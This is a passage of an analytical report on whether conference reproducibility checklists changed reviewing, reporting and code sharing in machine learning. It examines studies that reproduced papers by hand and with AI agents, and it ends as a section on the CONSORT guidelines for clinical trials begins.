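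According to ACL's *Reproducibility FAQs* (2021), reviewers rate the submission itself, "not simply based on the checklist responses", but the program chairs might also consider the answers when they make the final decisions. The answers could therefore affect acceptance even if reviewers ignored them. To isolate the effect on reviewers, organisers could show the answers to a random half of them and hide them from the rest, much as medical journals have randomised which reviewers get a reminder about reporting guidelines.

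### Credit for code, but few extra acceptances

At NAACL and ACL 2021, reviewers also scored each paper's reproducibility from 1 to 5. Papers whose authors said they had linked to code scored 0.30 points higher than those whose authors said they hadn't, the largest gap for any checklist item. Across all items, a Yes went with a score only 0.04 points above average. Reviewers may have been responding to the code itself, which they could see without looking at the checklist.

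This credit made little difference to acceptance. Across the four NLP conferences, authors claimed a code link for 45.9% of all submissions and 47.5% of accepted papers, so about 41% of papers with a claimed link were accepted, compared with about 38% of the rest.

One reason may be that reviewers treat reproducibility as a side issue. *Program Chairs’ Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores that reviewers gave for different qualities. Soundness and excitement, the two that mattered most for acceptance, had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean that they ranked papers identically. Reproducibility had a correlation of only 0.29 with soundness and 0.26 with excitement, so reviewers could easily consider a paper sound and exciting even if it was hard to reproduce.

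Another possible reason is that authors who share code differ from those who don't. At NeurIPS 2019, authors from companies were less likely than academics to provide code at submission, yet their papers had a higher acceptance rate. If the same was true at the NLP conferences, it would hide part of any advantage from sharing code. Magnusson and colleagues couldn't check this because their data didn't identify the authors.

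The gap was wider at ICML 2019, where the organisers had announced that they would consider whether code was available. Magnusson and colleagues cite figures showing that 36% of submissions and 43% of accepted papers had code at submission. The overall acceptance rate that year was 22.6%, which means about 27% of papers with code were accepted, compared with 20% of those without. The announcement may have persuaded reviewers to give code more weight, or the stronger teams may have had their code ready in time. ICML (2026) still tells authors that easy availability of code will count in the decision.

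### What conferences now ask of reviewers

A reviewer at NeurIPS or ICML can complete the review form without opening a checklist. The 2025 NeurIPS form had no question about the checklist. Some authors had put theirs in the supplementary material by mistake, and NeurIPS let reviewers decide whether to look at it there. Reviewers had to judge whether the authors had adequately addressed limitations and negative societal impact, which the checklist also covers, but they could simply write "yes".

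Reproducibility counts toward the overall score on that NeurIPS form. It defined an "Accept" as a paper with, among other things, good to excellent reproducibility, and listed inadequate reproducibility among the flaws that could justify a "Reject". The ICML (2026) form uses very similar definitions. It has separate ratings for soundness, presentation, significance and originality, but not for reproducibility. The NeurIPS (2026) reviewing criteria describe a superbly written paper as one that an expert could reproduce, but don't mention the checklist.

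NLP reviewers get firmer instructions. ACL (2023) told them on its review form to look at the checklist answers before writing questions, because the answers already cover some common ones. ACL Rolling Review tells them to consult the answers when they can't find details in the paper that they would need to reproduce an experiment. It also has every reviewer go through a list of possible grounds for desk rejection. Since December 2024, that list has included seriously inappropriate checklist answers, such as a Yes to questions that don't apply.

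This gives reviewers a reason to open the checklist, but doesn't ensure that they do. A reviewer who never looked can enter "None", just like one who found no problem. The contradictions that Jinnath and Zhao found in the EMNLP 2025 checklists date from after the new rule took effect. Reviewers may have excused some as honest mistakes, which ACL Rolling Review allows, but a contradiction is about the easiest fault to spot, since a reviewer can find it without reading the paper.

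Published reviews could provide more direct evidence than surveys. NeurIPS makes the reviews of accepted papers public, so researchers can search them for comments about the checklist. They would miss reviewers who used the answers without saying so, but they could find cases where a reviewer challenged an answer and the authors changed the paper in response.

### Little time to check

The default quota at ACL 2023 was six papers per reviewer, which Rogers and colleagues call "a significant workload" that can hardly improve the quality of reviews. With the 23-question checklist that EMNLP used in 2025, six papers would mean 138 answers to check against the text. Many reviewers are also inexperienced, and at least 26% of those at ACL 2023 were students. The organisers wrote training material that explained the checklist, but 13.4% of the reviewers who answered a survey question about training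 said they would probably never have time for it in any format. Only 11.4% of reviewers responded to the survey, and those who didn't are unlikely to have had more time.

The pressure has probably grown since then. Su and Su (2026), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, write that submissions to AI conferences have risen exponentially, while the number of good reviewers has grown much more slowly. Organisers have responded by drafting authors as reviewers. ICML (2026) requires authors to nominate a qualified reviewer with each paper they submit, and may reject every paper by a reviewer who neglects the job. NeurIPS can likewise reject papers by grossly negligent reviewers.

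NeurIPS (2026) also planned an experiment on AI-assisted reviewing for its 2026 conference. Separately for each paper, it would randomly assign reviewers to work unaided, use a language model freely, or use one with more structured guidance. Such help might give reviewers more time to compare the checklist answers with the paper. But the threat of sanctions gives them no reason to do so, because NeurIPS doesn't require reviewers to read the checklist.

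## Did machine learning papers report more after checklists arrived?

Machine learning papers report much more about their experiments than they did ten years ago. It is harder to tell whether checklists caused any of the increase, because it began before they arrived and conferences often introduced them alongside other changes.

### Early signs of an effect

Fewer than half of the papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2018 had code by the deadline for the final version. In 2019, the first year of the compulsory checklist, 74.4% did, according to Pineau and colleagues.

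But NeurIPS also adopted a code policy in 2019. In 2018, it had only allowed authors to upload code with their supplementary material. Under the new policy, it expected but didn't require code for accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. This policy explains the increase more directly than a checklist on which code was one of many questions.

ICML's results also suggest that the code policy mattered more than the checklist. In 2019 ICML had a code policy but no checklist, and 67% of its accepted papers had code by the final deadline. The NeurIPS organisers had also tried out a checklist on the final versions of the 2018 papers, so those papers weren't entirely free of one. That trial was a weak test, since authors saw the questions only after acceptance. Still, Pineau and colleagues link the increase to the policy, and they concluded that voluntary code submission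 was sufficient for the time being.

Dodge and other researchers read 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, which predated the NLP checklist, and noted which of ten details each one contained. In *Reproducibility in NLP*, Magnusson, Smith and Dodge compared those findings with authors' checklist answers for accepted papers at four NLP conferences in 2020 and 2021. Eight of the ten details were more common in the later data, including information on computing resources, hyperparameters, validation results and the spread of results.

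The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, though, because the earlier ones come from a reader's check of the papers and the later ones from authors' own answers. At NeurIPS 2019, reviewers confirmed only 71.5% of authors' claims to have provided code. If NLP authors overstated their reporting of other details to the same degree, an item with 70% Yes answers would appear in only about 50% of papers, and the change of method alone could produce an apparent increase of 20 points. The small sample adds uncertainty, since a share of 50% among 50 papers has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. A difference in coverage would instead make any increase look smaller, because the EMNLP 2018 sample included only papers with experimental results, and such details are more relevant to those papers than to the full range of papers in the later data.

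Magnusson and colleagues also found that reporting rates barely changed from one conference to the next after the checklist arrived. Excluding items affected by changes to the form, the largest gap between any two conferences averaged 2.2 percentage points per item. They interpret this as stagnation after an initial improvement. The checklist may have reminded researchers of a few things they had forgotten and then produced no further gains, but the same pattern would appear if it had no effect at all and the initial improvement came from the change of method.

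### Eleven years of papers from five conferences

The study by Coakley and colleagues, published in June 2026, avoids this problem by applying one method to papers from before and after the checklists. It covers all 56,800 main-conference papers from AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS between 2014 and 2024. The researchers set aside theoretical papers, which left 52,328, and looked for seven items in each:

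- pseudocode, meaning a structured outline of the algorithm
- released code
- a publicly available dataset
- the division of the data into training and test sets
- the hardware used
- the software used, with version numbers
- the experimental setup, such as hyperparameter values

There were too many papers to read by hand, so the researchers gave the text of each one to a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every item, the model had to give an answer and quote the passage that supported it. Its instructions said not to count promises to release code later or code available on request. "On a GPU" didn't count as reporting hardware unless the paper also gave the GPU model or a similar detail.

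The researchers developed the instructions on 400 papers that an earlier team had labelled by hand. They started with 20 possible items and dropped those that the model couldn't identify reliably and those that appeared in almost all or almost no papers. The seven remaining items were therefore selected partly for being easy to detect, and they exclude some of the statistical details on conference checklists, such as error bars and the number of runs. A checklist could improve the reporting of those details without affecting this study's results.

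Coakley and colleagues tested the finished method on another 160 papers, which they drew at random from the full set and labelled by hand. The model's labels matched theirs on 97.5% of papers for hardware, 93.1% for code and 80.0% for experimental setup. Most of the model's mistakes were false positives. The reported error rates imply that 74 of the 160 papers had released code according to the human readers, and 81 according to the model. For experimental setup, the human count was 101 and the model's was 131. The study therefore somewhat overstates how many papers report these items, but an error of constant size would not create or hide a change in the trend.

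One kind of error, however, can occur only in papers written after the checklist was introduced. Some published NeurIPS papers include the completed checklist, and the model read it with the rest of the paper. In one NeurIPS 2022 paper, the model counted code as available because the authors had answered Yes to the checklist question about code, but the human reader found none. Such errors would make the checklist appear more effective than it was.

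The long-term improvement is far too large to result from such errors. The share of papers containing at least five of the seven items rose from 8% in 2014 to 43% in 2024. The share with released code rose from 13% to 69%, the share using public datasets from 68% to 91%, and the share with both from 11% to 64%. The researchers based their separate estimate of how many results can be reproduced on this last share.

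A change in the mix of academic and company papers doesn't explain the improvement either. The share of papers with at least one company author has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021, but these papers and purely academic ones report about equally well. Coakley and colleagues compared the two groups for every item, conference and year. Purely academic papers had the higher reporting rate in 177 comparisons and papers with a company author in 200, with one tie.

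### Where reporting sped up

Coakley and colleagues then compared the trends before and after each checklist. For each of seven items at five conferences, they fitted one straight line to the data before the checklist and another to the data after it. The later slope was higher in 15 of the 35 pairs. If checklists made no difference and each slope were equally likely to rise or fall, there would be 17.5 rises on average, and 15 or more would occur 84% of the time (p = 0.84). The researchers found no statistical evidence that checklists had sped up the improvement.

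The overall count combines conferences with very different results. The table below, calculated from the published slopes, shows the results for each conference, both for all items and for only those the conference asked about.

| Conference | Rule and first year | Slopes that rose | Only items asked about | Hardware, points a year before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Checklist, 2019 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 0.81, then 11.74 |
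| AAAI | Checklist, 2021 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 6 | 1.05, then 1.92 |
| IJCAI | Checklist, 2021 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 7 | −0.34, then 1.23 |
| ICLR | Optional statement, 2022 | 3 of 7 | 1 of 2 | 1.62, then 2.17 |
| ICML | Checklist, 2023 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 5 | 1.56, then 7.35 |

Five of the seven slopes rose at NeurIPS, compared with 10 of 28 at the other four conferences combined. The two NeurIPS slopes that fell were for code and public datasets. The fall for code was tiny, and it fell even though the model sometimes mistook a checklist answer for released code. Five rises out of seven could easily be luck, since seven coin tosses produce at least five heads 23% of the time.

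Counting only the items that the conferences asked about adds little support for checklists. The slope rose for 12 of the 26 items they asked about (46%) and for 3 of the 9 they didn't (33%). With numbers this small, a different result for one or two items would remove the difference.

Stricter rules did not clearly produce better results. AAAI requires authors to complete its checklist, while IJCAI provides one but, according to Magnusson and colleagues, doesn't collect the answers. Yet four slopes rose at IJCAI and only one at AAAI. One of the IJCAI rises only meant that the share of papers with pseudocode fell more slowly after the checklist than before.

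Hardware is the clearest exception, and the only item whose slope rose at all five conferences. At 11.74 points a year, the share of NeurIPS papers that describe their hardware would have grown by almost 60 points between 2019 and 2024. Misread checklists can't explain much of this, because the model made only four mistakes about hardware in the 160 test papers, about 50 of which came from NeurIPS.

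A general interest in computing costs is also unlikely to explain most of the increase, because it should have affected ICLR too. ICLR attracts similar research but had only an optional statement, which didn't ask about hardware, and its slope rose by about half a point a year. The NeurIPS checklist probably caused many authors to describe their hardware. Hardware is easy to report, since authors know which machines they used and can describe them in one sentence after the experiments.

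But the checklists at AAAI and IJCAI also asked about hardware, and the slopes there rose by only 0.9 and 1.6 points a year. The slopes don't show what made the question more effective at NeurIPS. NeurIPS also replaced its original checklist with a broader one in 2021, so the later slope combines the effects of both.

### Could the slopes hide an effect?

A comparison of slopes can miss a sudden improvement. Suppose a checklist raises the share of papers with code from 40% to 60% in its first year, and growth then continues at the old rate. The trend lines before and after the checklist have the same slope, and the gain appears only as a jump between them. Coakley and colleagues would count this large gain as no effect.

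The published totals can be used to check roughly for such a jump in 2019, the year the researchers used as the dividing line when they combined all five conferences. The share of papers with code rose by 56 points between 2014 and 2024. Growth of 4.24 points a year up to 2018 accounts for about 17 of those points, and growth of 5.76 points a year from 2019 accounts for about 29. That leaves around 10 points between 2018 and 2019, roughly twice the normal annual increase. For public datasets, the same calculation leaves about 3 points, which isn't unusual.

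So code sharing may well have jumped in 2019, but the calculation assumes that the first and last years lie on the fitted lines, and an error of a few points in either year could remove the excess. A real jump would also have coincided with the new code policies at NeurIPS and ICML, so it would not be clear evidence that the checklist caused it. Coakley and colleagues have released the model's answers for every paper, which another team could use to test each conference for a jump.

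Another weakness is that some items had little room to improve. By 2024, 91% of papers used public datasets, and some of the rest had good reasons not to, such as patient privacy. Descriptions of experimental setup probably also had little room to improve at AAAI. About three quarters of papers in the earliest AAAI and IJCAI volumes already included them, and the AAAI share then grew by more than 3 percentage points a year until 2020.

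However, this doesn't show that checklists worked. When public datasets and experimental setup are excluded, the slope still rose in only about half of the cases (12 of 25). A lack of room for improvement also doesn't explain why reporting of data splits got worse. At IJCAI, whose checklist asked about splits, the share of papers reporting them had grown by 3.91 points a year and then shrank by 2.24 points a year. Perhaps more of the later papers tested existing language models and so had no training set of their own to describe.

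The overall result doesn't depend on ICML or ICLR. ICML has only two years of later papers, so it provides little evidence in either direction, and excluding it changes the count to 13 of 28. Also excluding ICLR, because its statement was optional, changes the count to 10 of 21.

The p-value is less informative than it looks. The test treats the 35 cases as independent, but the data for all seven items at a conference come from the same papers, and many researchers submit to several of the conferences, so the study contains less information than 35 separate experiments would. Even if the cases were independent, the slope would have had to rise in at least 23 of them to reach the usual threshold for significance. The test also ignores the size of each change, so the fall of 0.13 points for code at NeurIPS counts as much as the rise of almost 11 points for hardware.

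Comparing conferences could also understate the effect of the NeurIPS checklist, because the checklist may have changed reporting at the others. By the time AAAI and IJCAI introduced checklists in 2021, many of their authors had probably already filled in the one at NeurIPS. Someone who describes the hardware in a paper for NeurIPS will usually leave the description in when resubmitting the paper to ICLR, so reporting would improve at ICLR even before it had its own rule.

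Authors' choice of conference could bias the result the other way. If careless authors avoided NeurIPS because of the checklist, its papers would improve even if nobody changed their habits. Submissions rose 39%, from 4,856 in 2018 to 6,743 in 2019, so there was no sign of a mass departure, but those figures don't show who the additional authors were.

These objections leave room for a one-off gain or modest effects on particular items, but they don't make a broad, lasting acceleration likely. The count stays close to half however one selects the cases, and much of the growth in code sharing came before any of these conferences had a checklist. Coakley and colleagues suggest that checklists may have been a response to the same movement towards openness that was already changing the papers.

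### Did code sharing fall in 2025?

More recent figures appear to show the trend reversing. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, studied 55,377 papers from 2021 to 2025 at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the computer vision conferences CVPR and ICCV. They searched each paper for web addresses, used a language model to pick the one most likely to lead to the authors' code, and tried to download the repository, the online folder containing the code. They then used the model to check whether the repository contained code for training or testing. They report a marked decline in 2025 at all five conferences.

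Their own counts support a weaker claim. The share of papers with training or test code fell from 46.3% in 2024 to 44.1% at CVPR and from 51.0% to 49.3% at NeurIPS. At ICCV, which meets every other year, it fell from 48.0% in 2023 to 41.0%. It stayed at 53.0% at ICLR and rose from 44.1% to 44.4% at ICML. The share with training code fell at all five conferences, by about 1 percentage point at ICML and up to 11 points at NeurIPS and ICCV.

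Late releases may explain some of the decline. Authors often publish a repository that says "code coming soon" and fill it months later, if at all. Hicsonmez and colleagues collected their citation counts in January 2026. If they checked the repositories at about the same time, authors at NeurIPS 2025, held in December, had had only a few weeks after the conference to add their code, while those from 2021 had had four years. The pattern across conferences partly fits this explanation. The share fell at ICCV (October) and NeurIPS (December) and held up at ICLR (April) and ICML (July). CVPR, held in June, fits less well.

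The NeurIPS figures for 2025 also undercount shared code if the model sometimes picked a link from the checklist instead of the authors' own. The number of NeurIPS papers without a web address dropped from 684 in 2023 to 2 in 2024, probably because the published files began to include the checklist, whose instructions contain links. In 2025, the model identified a likely code address in 96% of NeurIPS papers, but 41% of those addresses didn't lead to a repository that the researchers could download, compared with 25% in 2024.

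Hicsonmez and colleagues adjusted the model's instructions until its results matched human judgement on 100 papers, but they don't report testing it on a separate sample. They say the remaining errors slightly exaggerate how many papers have code. A decline in 2025 is therefore possible, especially for training code, but someone would have to check the same papers again a year or two later to confirm it. If the decline is real, NeurIPS's compulsory checklist didn't prevent it.

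### Why estimates of code sharing differ so much

Estimates of how many papers from 2024 have code range from a fifth to more than two thirds, mainly because researchers count different things. In *Paper2Code* (2025), Seo, Baek and colleagues searched only abstracts for addresses on GitHub, where most researchers publish their code. In *Position* (2025), Wolter and Veeramacheneni searched whole papers for GitHub links and kept those that led to an active repository. Dividing their counts by the number of accepted papers gives about 39% at each of the three conferences they studied.

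| Source | What counted as having code | Share of 2024 papers |
|---|---|---|
| *Paper2Code* | GitHub address in the abstract | 19.5% |
| Wolter and Veeramacheneni | Link in the paper to an active GitHub repository | about 39% |
| Hicsonmez and colleagues | Downloadable repository with training or test code | about 49% |
| Coakley and colleagues | Link or clear statement of release in the text | 69% |

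The first three figures cover ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, while the last also covers AAAI and IJCAI and excludes theoretical papers. Theoretical papers made up 6% of the total in 2024, so excluding them raises the share by about 3 points at most. Correcting for the model's overcounting of code would lower the 69% to about 63%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from papers that announce code but have no repository containing it. Coakley and colleagues accepted code in supplementary files and didn't follow any links. Hicsonmez and colleagues could download a repository for 62% of the 2024 papers at the three conferences, but about a fifth of those repositories held no training or test code.

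The two largest studies report different levels of code sharing but closely matching recent trends. At ICLR, Coakley and colleagues found no growth from 2022 to 2024, and Hicsonmez and colleagues found an increase of less than one point. At ICML, the two studies found increases of 1.4 and 1.5 points from 2023 to 2024. This agreement makes it less likely that errors by either study's language model produced the trends at these two conferences.

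NeurIPS advises authors who release code to include a licence and a file listing the software that the code depends on. Wolter and Veeramacheneni found that repositories linked from NeurIPS papers in 2024 were no more likely to have a dependency file than those from ICML or ICLR, and were the least likely to have a licence. At ICML, only 39.2% had a dependency file of either of the two usual kinds. The share there rose slightly in 2020, when the NeurIPS advice appeared, but most repositories still don't meet it.

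How shared code is counted also matters for the early success at NeurIPS. The 74.4% for 2019 apparently comes from what authors reported at the deadline, whereas Hicsonmez and colleagues found a repository with training or test code for only 38% of NeurIPS papers from 2021. Code sharing is unlikely to have halved in two years, so the earlier figure probably includes code in supplementary files and repositories that have since disappeared or never held much. Pineau and colleagues give only an upper limit for 2018 and don't explain how it was measured, so the size of the increase from 2018 to 2019 is unknown.

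## Are the results more reproducible?

Nobody has directly tested whether machine learning results became easier to reproduce after checklists arrived. The two main attempts to reproduce results by hand cover papers published before 2018, when the main conferences had no checklists. The large attempts by AI agents cover papers from 2025 and 2026, when NeurIPS and ICML both had one. One published estimate spans the introduction of checklists and puts the rise in reproducibility at 28% to 64%, but it was calculated from what papers share, without rerunning their experiments.

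Fuller reporting should help, but a well-documented result can still fail to reproduce. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe code that doesn't match the paper, and scores that depend on an undisclosed trick, such as combining the predictions of several models. Researchers may also stop training at the point where the model does best on the test data, or train several times and keep the best run. Even if their paper stated the hyperparameters, hardware and data split correctly, a team that followed it exactly would get lower scores. A checklist would help only if it included a question about these practices and the authors disclosed them.

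### 255 papers without the authors' code

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports the largest attempt to reproduce papers by hand. Working alone between 2012 and 2017, Raff tried to implement the methods of 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, without looking at the authors' code. This is harder than rerunning a program, but it also guards against repeating the program's mistakes. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if the new code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. The match could be loose, so a 300-fold speed-up was close enough to a claimed 700-fold one. Raff reproduced 162 of the papers, or 63.5%.

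For 50 of the papers, Raff wrote to the authors, and reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied (85%) and one of the 24 whose authors didn't (4%). Raff didn't contact authors about the other 205 papers and reproduced 139 of them (68%). Raff therefore probably wrote mostly about papers that were already proving hard to reproduce, and the 4% doesn't apply to papers in general.

Raff recalls that the failures came mainly from unclear notation, missing steps or hyperparameters, and formulas left for readers to derive. Raff rarely suspected that a result was false. This suggests that the replies helped by supplying missing details. But selection may explain part of the gap, and Raff adds that a reply may have motivated the person reproducing the paper.

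Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which ones were linked to successful reproduction. Conference checklists ask about both hyperparameters and hardware. Stating the hyperparameters was clearly linked to success (p < 0.001), but describing the hardware was not (p = 0.26). The best-documented effect of the NeurIPS checklist is that more authors report their hardware, which may have done little for reproducibility.

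The results for pseudocode show why an item's presence in a paper can be a poor guide to its value. Papers with very detailed pseudocode or none at all reproduced well, while papers with only a terse list of steps reproduced badly. A checklist item that only requires pseudocode would give the terse list full credit.

Raff's success in reproducing a paper was not significantly linked to its year of publication, its venue or whether its code had been released. The result for code is unsurprising because Raff never used it. The lack of a trend over time suggests that papers weren't becoming easier to implement from their text alone in the decades before checklists, although most of the sample dates from 2000 or later.

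These findings depend on one person's skills and interests. Raff chose many of the papers while building a software library, and he never managed to reproduce a paper that needed a computing cluster. Persistence also mattered, since one success took four and a half years of intermittent work.

### Twenty-two highly cited papers

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) used the original code when they could find it. They selected the ten most cited experimental AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, dropped eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't get, and spent at most 40 hours on each of the remaining 22. Of the seven papers with shared code and data, they reproduced six at least in part (86%). Of the 15 with shared data only, they reproduced five (33%).

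Those percentages include partial successes, and the standard for a partial success was low. For one paper without shared code, the team completed about eight of 68 experiments and only one of the eight agreed with the original, yet the paper counts toward the 33%. For one paper with code, they completed one experiment out of ten, which agreed, and the paper counts toward the 86%. If only full successes count, the rates are five of seven papers with code (71%) and one of 15 without (7%).

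The time limit was a much greater obstacle for papers without code, because the team had to write the programs before running anything. They completed no experiments in five of the ten failures in that group, so those five attempts provide no evidence that the original results were wrong. Raff, who had no fixed time limit and used none of the authors' code, succeeded almost twice as often as the team did with that group. Some of the gap between 33% and 86% may therefore be due to the 40-hour limit.

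Gundersen and colleagues also looked for problems that were more common in the papers they couldn't reproduce. In five papers, the dataset they found online didn't match the one described, and in four, the authors hadn't explained how they divided the data for training and testing. The team reproduced none of these papers. Unlike Raff, they found no link between missing hyperparameters and failure. But they sorted only 22 papers by 20 kinds of problem, so chance could easily have produced these patterns.

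### The estimate of a rise from 28% to 64%

Coakley and colleagues, who include Gundersen, applied these two success rates to their own counts of what papers shared. For each year, they multiplied the share of papers with code and public data by 0.86, multiplied the share with public data only by 0.33, and added the results:

- 2014: (0.11 × 0.86) + (0.57 × 0.33) = 0.09 + 0.19 = 0.28
- 2024: (0.64 × 0.86) + (0.27 × 0.33) = 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64

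The remaining papers, 32% in 2014 and 9% in 2024, used private data. Coakley and colleagues regard these papers' reproducibility as unknown, but their calculation in effect treats them all as failures, because the papers add nothing to the sum.

The two success rates stay the same in every year, so the estimate can rise only if more papers share code or use public data. It therefore provides no evidence about the effect of checklists beyond the trend in sharing, and code sharing didn't clearly speed up after checklists arrived.

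The estimate is also very imprecise, because both success rates come from the same 22 papers. The 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 97% for six successes out of seven, and about 15% to 58% for five out of 15. The estimate for 2024 would be 35% if both rates were at the bottom of their intervals and 78% if both were at the top.

Other reasonable choices change the result as well:

| Success rates used | 2014 | 2024 |
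|---|---|---|
| As published (86% with code and data, 33% with data only) | 28% | 64% |
| As published, but leaving out papers with private data | 42% | 70% |
| Full successes only (71% and 7%) | 12% | 48% |
| Raff's rate for papers without code (86% and 63.5%) | 46% | 72% |
| A lower rate for papers with code (32% and 33%) | 22% | 29% |

In three earlier studies that Gundersen and colleagues cite, researchers ran shared code and could repeat only 25%, 26% and 32% of the work they examined. The last row uses the highest of these rates, which is probably too pessimistic for machine learning. One of the studies covered computer systems research and another covered only eight NLP papers. Running code as it stands also differs from spending up to 40 hours getting it to work.

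The estimate rises in every row, but the gain ranges from 7 to 36 points. Two further problems probably make the 2024 figure too high. Gundersen and colleagues tested highly cited papers, which may be unusually sound. They also made sure the code existed, whereas Coakley and colleagues accepted a paper's statement that it did. Coakley and colleagues call the estimate "highly uncertain". Reproducibility has probably improved since 2014, if only because outsiders can now get the code for many more papers, but we can't tell from these data by how much.

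### The NeurIPS reproducibility challenge

In 2019, the first year its checklist was compulsory, NeurIPS ran a reproducibility challenge that invited volunteers to check the claims of accepted papers. The challenge opened on October 31, just after the deadline for final versions, so that participants could use any code the authors had released. Participants from 73 institutions, including students who did it as a course project, signed up to check 173 papers, about 12% of those accepted. NeurIPS reviewers assessed 84 of the reports they submitted.

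The challenge didn't produce a success rate. Pineau and colleagues explain that most reports were too nuanced to reduce to a "reproducibility score". A rate would have been hard to interpret anyway, because participants chose which papers to reproduce and every paper had a completed checklist. Similar challenges in 2018 and 2019 covered papers submitted to ICLR, which had no checklist, and could have provided a rough comparison if someone had scored all the reports in the same way.

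The organisers acknowledged that they had no conclusive evidence that the checklist, the challenge or the code policy had affected quality. They saw the growing number of volunteers as encouraging, but this number reflects interest in reproducing papers and does not measure how often the attempts succeed.

### Thousands of attempts by AI agents

Labour has always been the main obstacle to testing papers in large numbers. AI agents, language models that can write and run code over many steps, have greatly reduced the work required. NeurIPS included AI tools for replicating papers as a topic in its 2026 call for reproduction studies.

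Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, asked four agents to reproduce results from the same 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. The researchers chose one result per paper in advance and decided how close the agent had to come to it. Each result came from the experiment that needed the fewest resources while still supporting the paper's main claim. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when the authors had released code, data and the trained model. The best rate fell to 27% when the agent had to train the model itself, and to 15% when it also had to write the code.

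This supports the view that shared materials help, but the agents' tasks also differed between groups. An agent given a trained model often only has to measure the model's score, which can confirm a number in the paper without showing that the paper's method would produce such a model again.

The low rates also reflect the agents' limits. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of the available computing time, and the most common mistake was to rewrite a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and no human tried the same papers for comparison. So the 41% doesn't mean the other 59% of papers are irreproducible.

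To set the project's computing budgets, the researchers needed to know how much computing each chosen experiment would take. They could get this directly from the paper for only 20 of the 100 experiments and had to estimate the rest. Many NeurIPS authors now name their hardware, but apparently few give enough detail to show how much computing a particular experiment needs.

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, helped organise a much larger effort, a public challenge on that year's ICML papers. Participants used coding agents, and Hugging Face's instructions for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, set the goal of reproducing the major claims of every paper. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51%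 of the papers and counted 266 (12%) as fully reproduced. It rated at least one claim as false or disputed in 23%.

Those verdicts are provisional. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 of the papers. Hugging Face's published rules also allowed a toy or synthetic version of an experiment when the real one was infeasible, and success on a toy version is weak evidence for the claim. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, describe a case where the organisers had to withdraw a finding that a paper was wrong. The agent's reproduction had compared running times in different units.

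Dong and colleagues used a checklist in their audit of 36 papers at STAI-X 2026, a smaller conference. For every table and figure with experimental results, each paper's authors stated which command would reproduce it, what output to expect, and whether the shared materials could reproduce all, part or none of it. An agent then ran what it could, and its checks succeeded for 48 of the 133 tables and figures (36%).

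The audit found no reason to ask the authors for anything in 68 of the 85 unsuccessful checks. Authors weren't at fault, for instance, if they had declared that the data were private or that the full experiment would take too long. Human reviewers approved 20 requests, across ten papers, to clarify or fix problems such as missing code and differences between the code and the paper. The reviewers closed all 20 based on the authors' responses, though in some cases nobody had confirmed the full result.

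The researchers then repeated the audit of those ten papers with completed and with blank checklists. The authors' answers changed which code the agent inspected and whether it asked for corrections. This shows that a checklist can guide an agent, but not whether authors who complete one carefully write more reproducible papers.

Each of these projects covers one conference in one year. Its papers were all subject to the same rules, so it can't show whether a venue's policy makes a difference. No one appears to have compared reproduction rates between papers whose authors gave different checklist answers, either. This would be fairly easy to do for the NeurIPS 2025 papers, because the conference publishes the checklists and Salunkhe and colleagues have released the graded record of every run. But with 100 papers, the comparison could detect only a large difference.

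### What a decisive test would measure

A decisive test would measure how often independent teams can reproduce a paper's main result. Organisers would randomly assign authors to different checklists. The teams would try to reproduce a random sample of papers from each group, including papers without code or data. They would choose the claim to test in advance, spend the same effort on every paper and not know which checklist its authors had received. It would be most practical to compare the current form with a more demanding one, such as the STAI-X form, which requires separate answers for each result.

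The teams would need to try to reproduce each paper twice, once with everything the authors had released and once from the paper alone. If the new checklist only led more authors to release code, only the success rate with the released materials would rise. The teams should also record why each attempt failed, because a better checklist could get authors to report a missing hyperparameter but couldn't fix a result that was wrong to begin with.

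Such a test would need about 385 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%. At 40 hours per paper, attempting each one once would take roughly 31,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work for one person. The agent runs in *RECLAIM* cost about $12 each, so one agent run per paper would cost less than $10,000 in total.

Agents would make the measurement noisier, though. If an agent missed half of the reproducible results in both groups, the measured rise would be from 25% to 30%, and the test would need about 1,250 papers per group. One attempt per paper would still cost only about $30,000 in total. Stronger agents would miss fewer results, but each run might cost more.

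Researchers could also have the same agent try to reproduce random samples of papers from before and after 2019, taken from NeurIPS and from ICLR, which had no checklist. Old code often stops working as other software changes, and the agent's training data may include the code of well-known papers, but both problems should affect the two conferences about equally. Even a clear improvement at NeurIPS could be due to its 2019 code policy instead of the checklist.

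## Did CONSORT improve the reporting of clinical trials?

CONSORT is more than twenty years older than the machine learning checklists, and researchers have measured its effects many times. Reports of clinical trials have clearly improved since CONSORT came out in 1996. It is less clear how much of the improvement is due to CONSORT, and many reports still lack basic details.

### Details that can hide bias

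CONSORT's developers wanted readers to be able to judge whether the way a trial was run could have biased its result. One of them, Douglas Altman, wrote in 1996 that "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". Investigators can conceal the allocation sequence from the staff who enrol patients, for example by using sealed envelopes or having a central office assign each patient. If a paper says only that the trial was randomised, readers can't tell whether the investigators did this.

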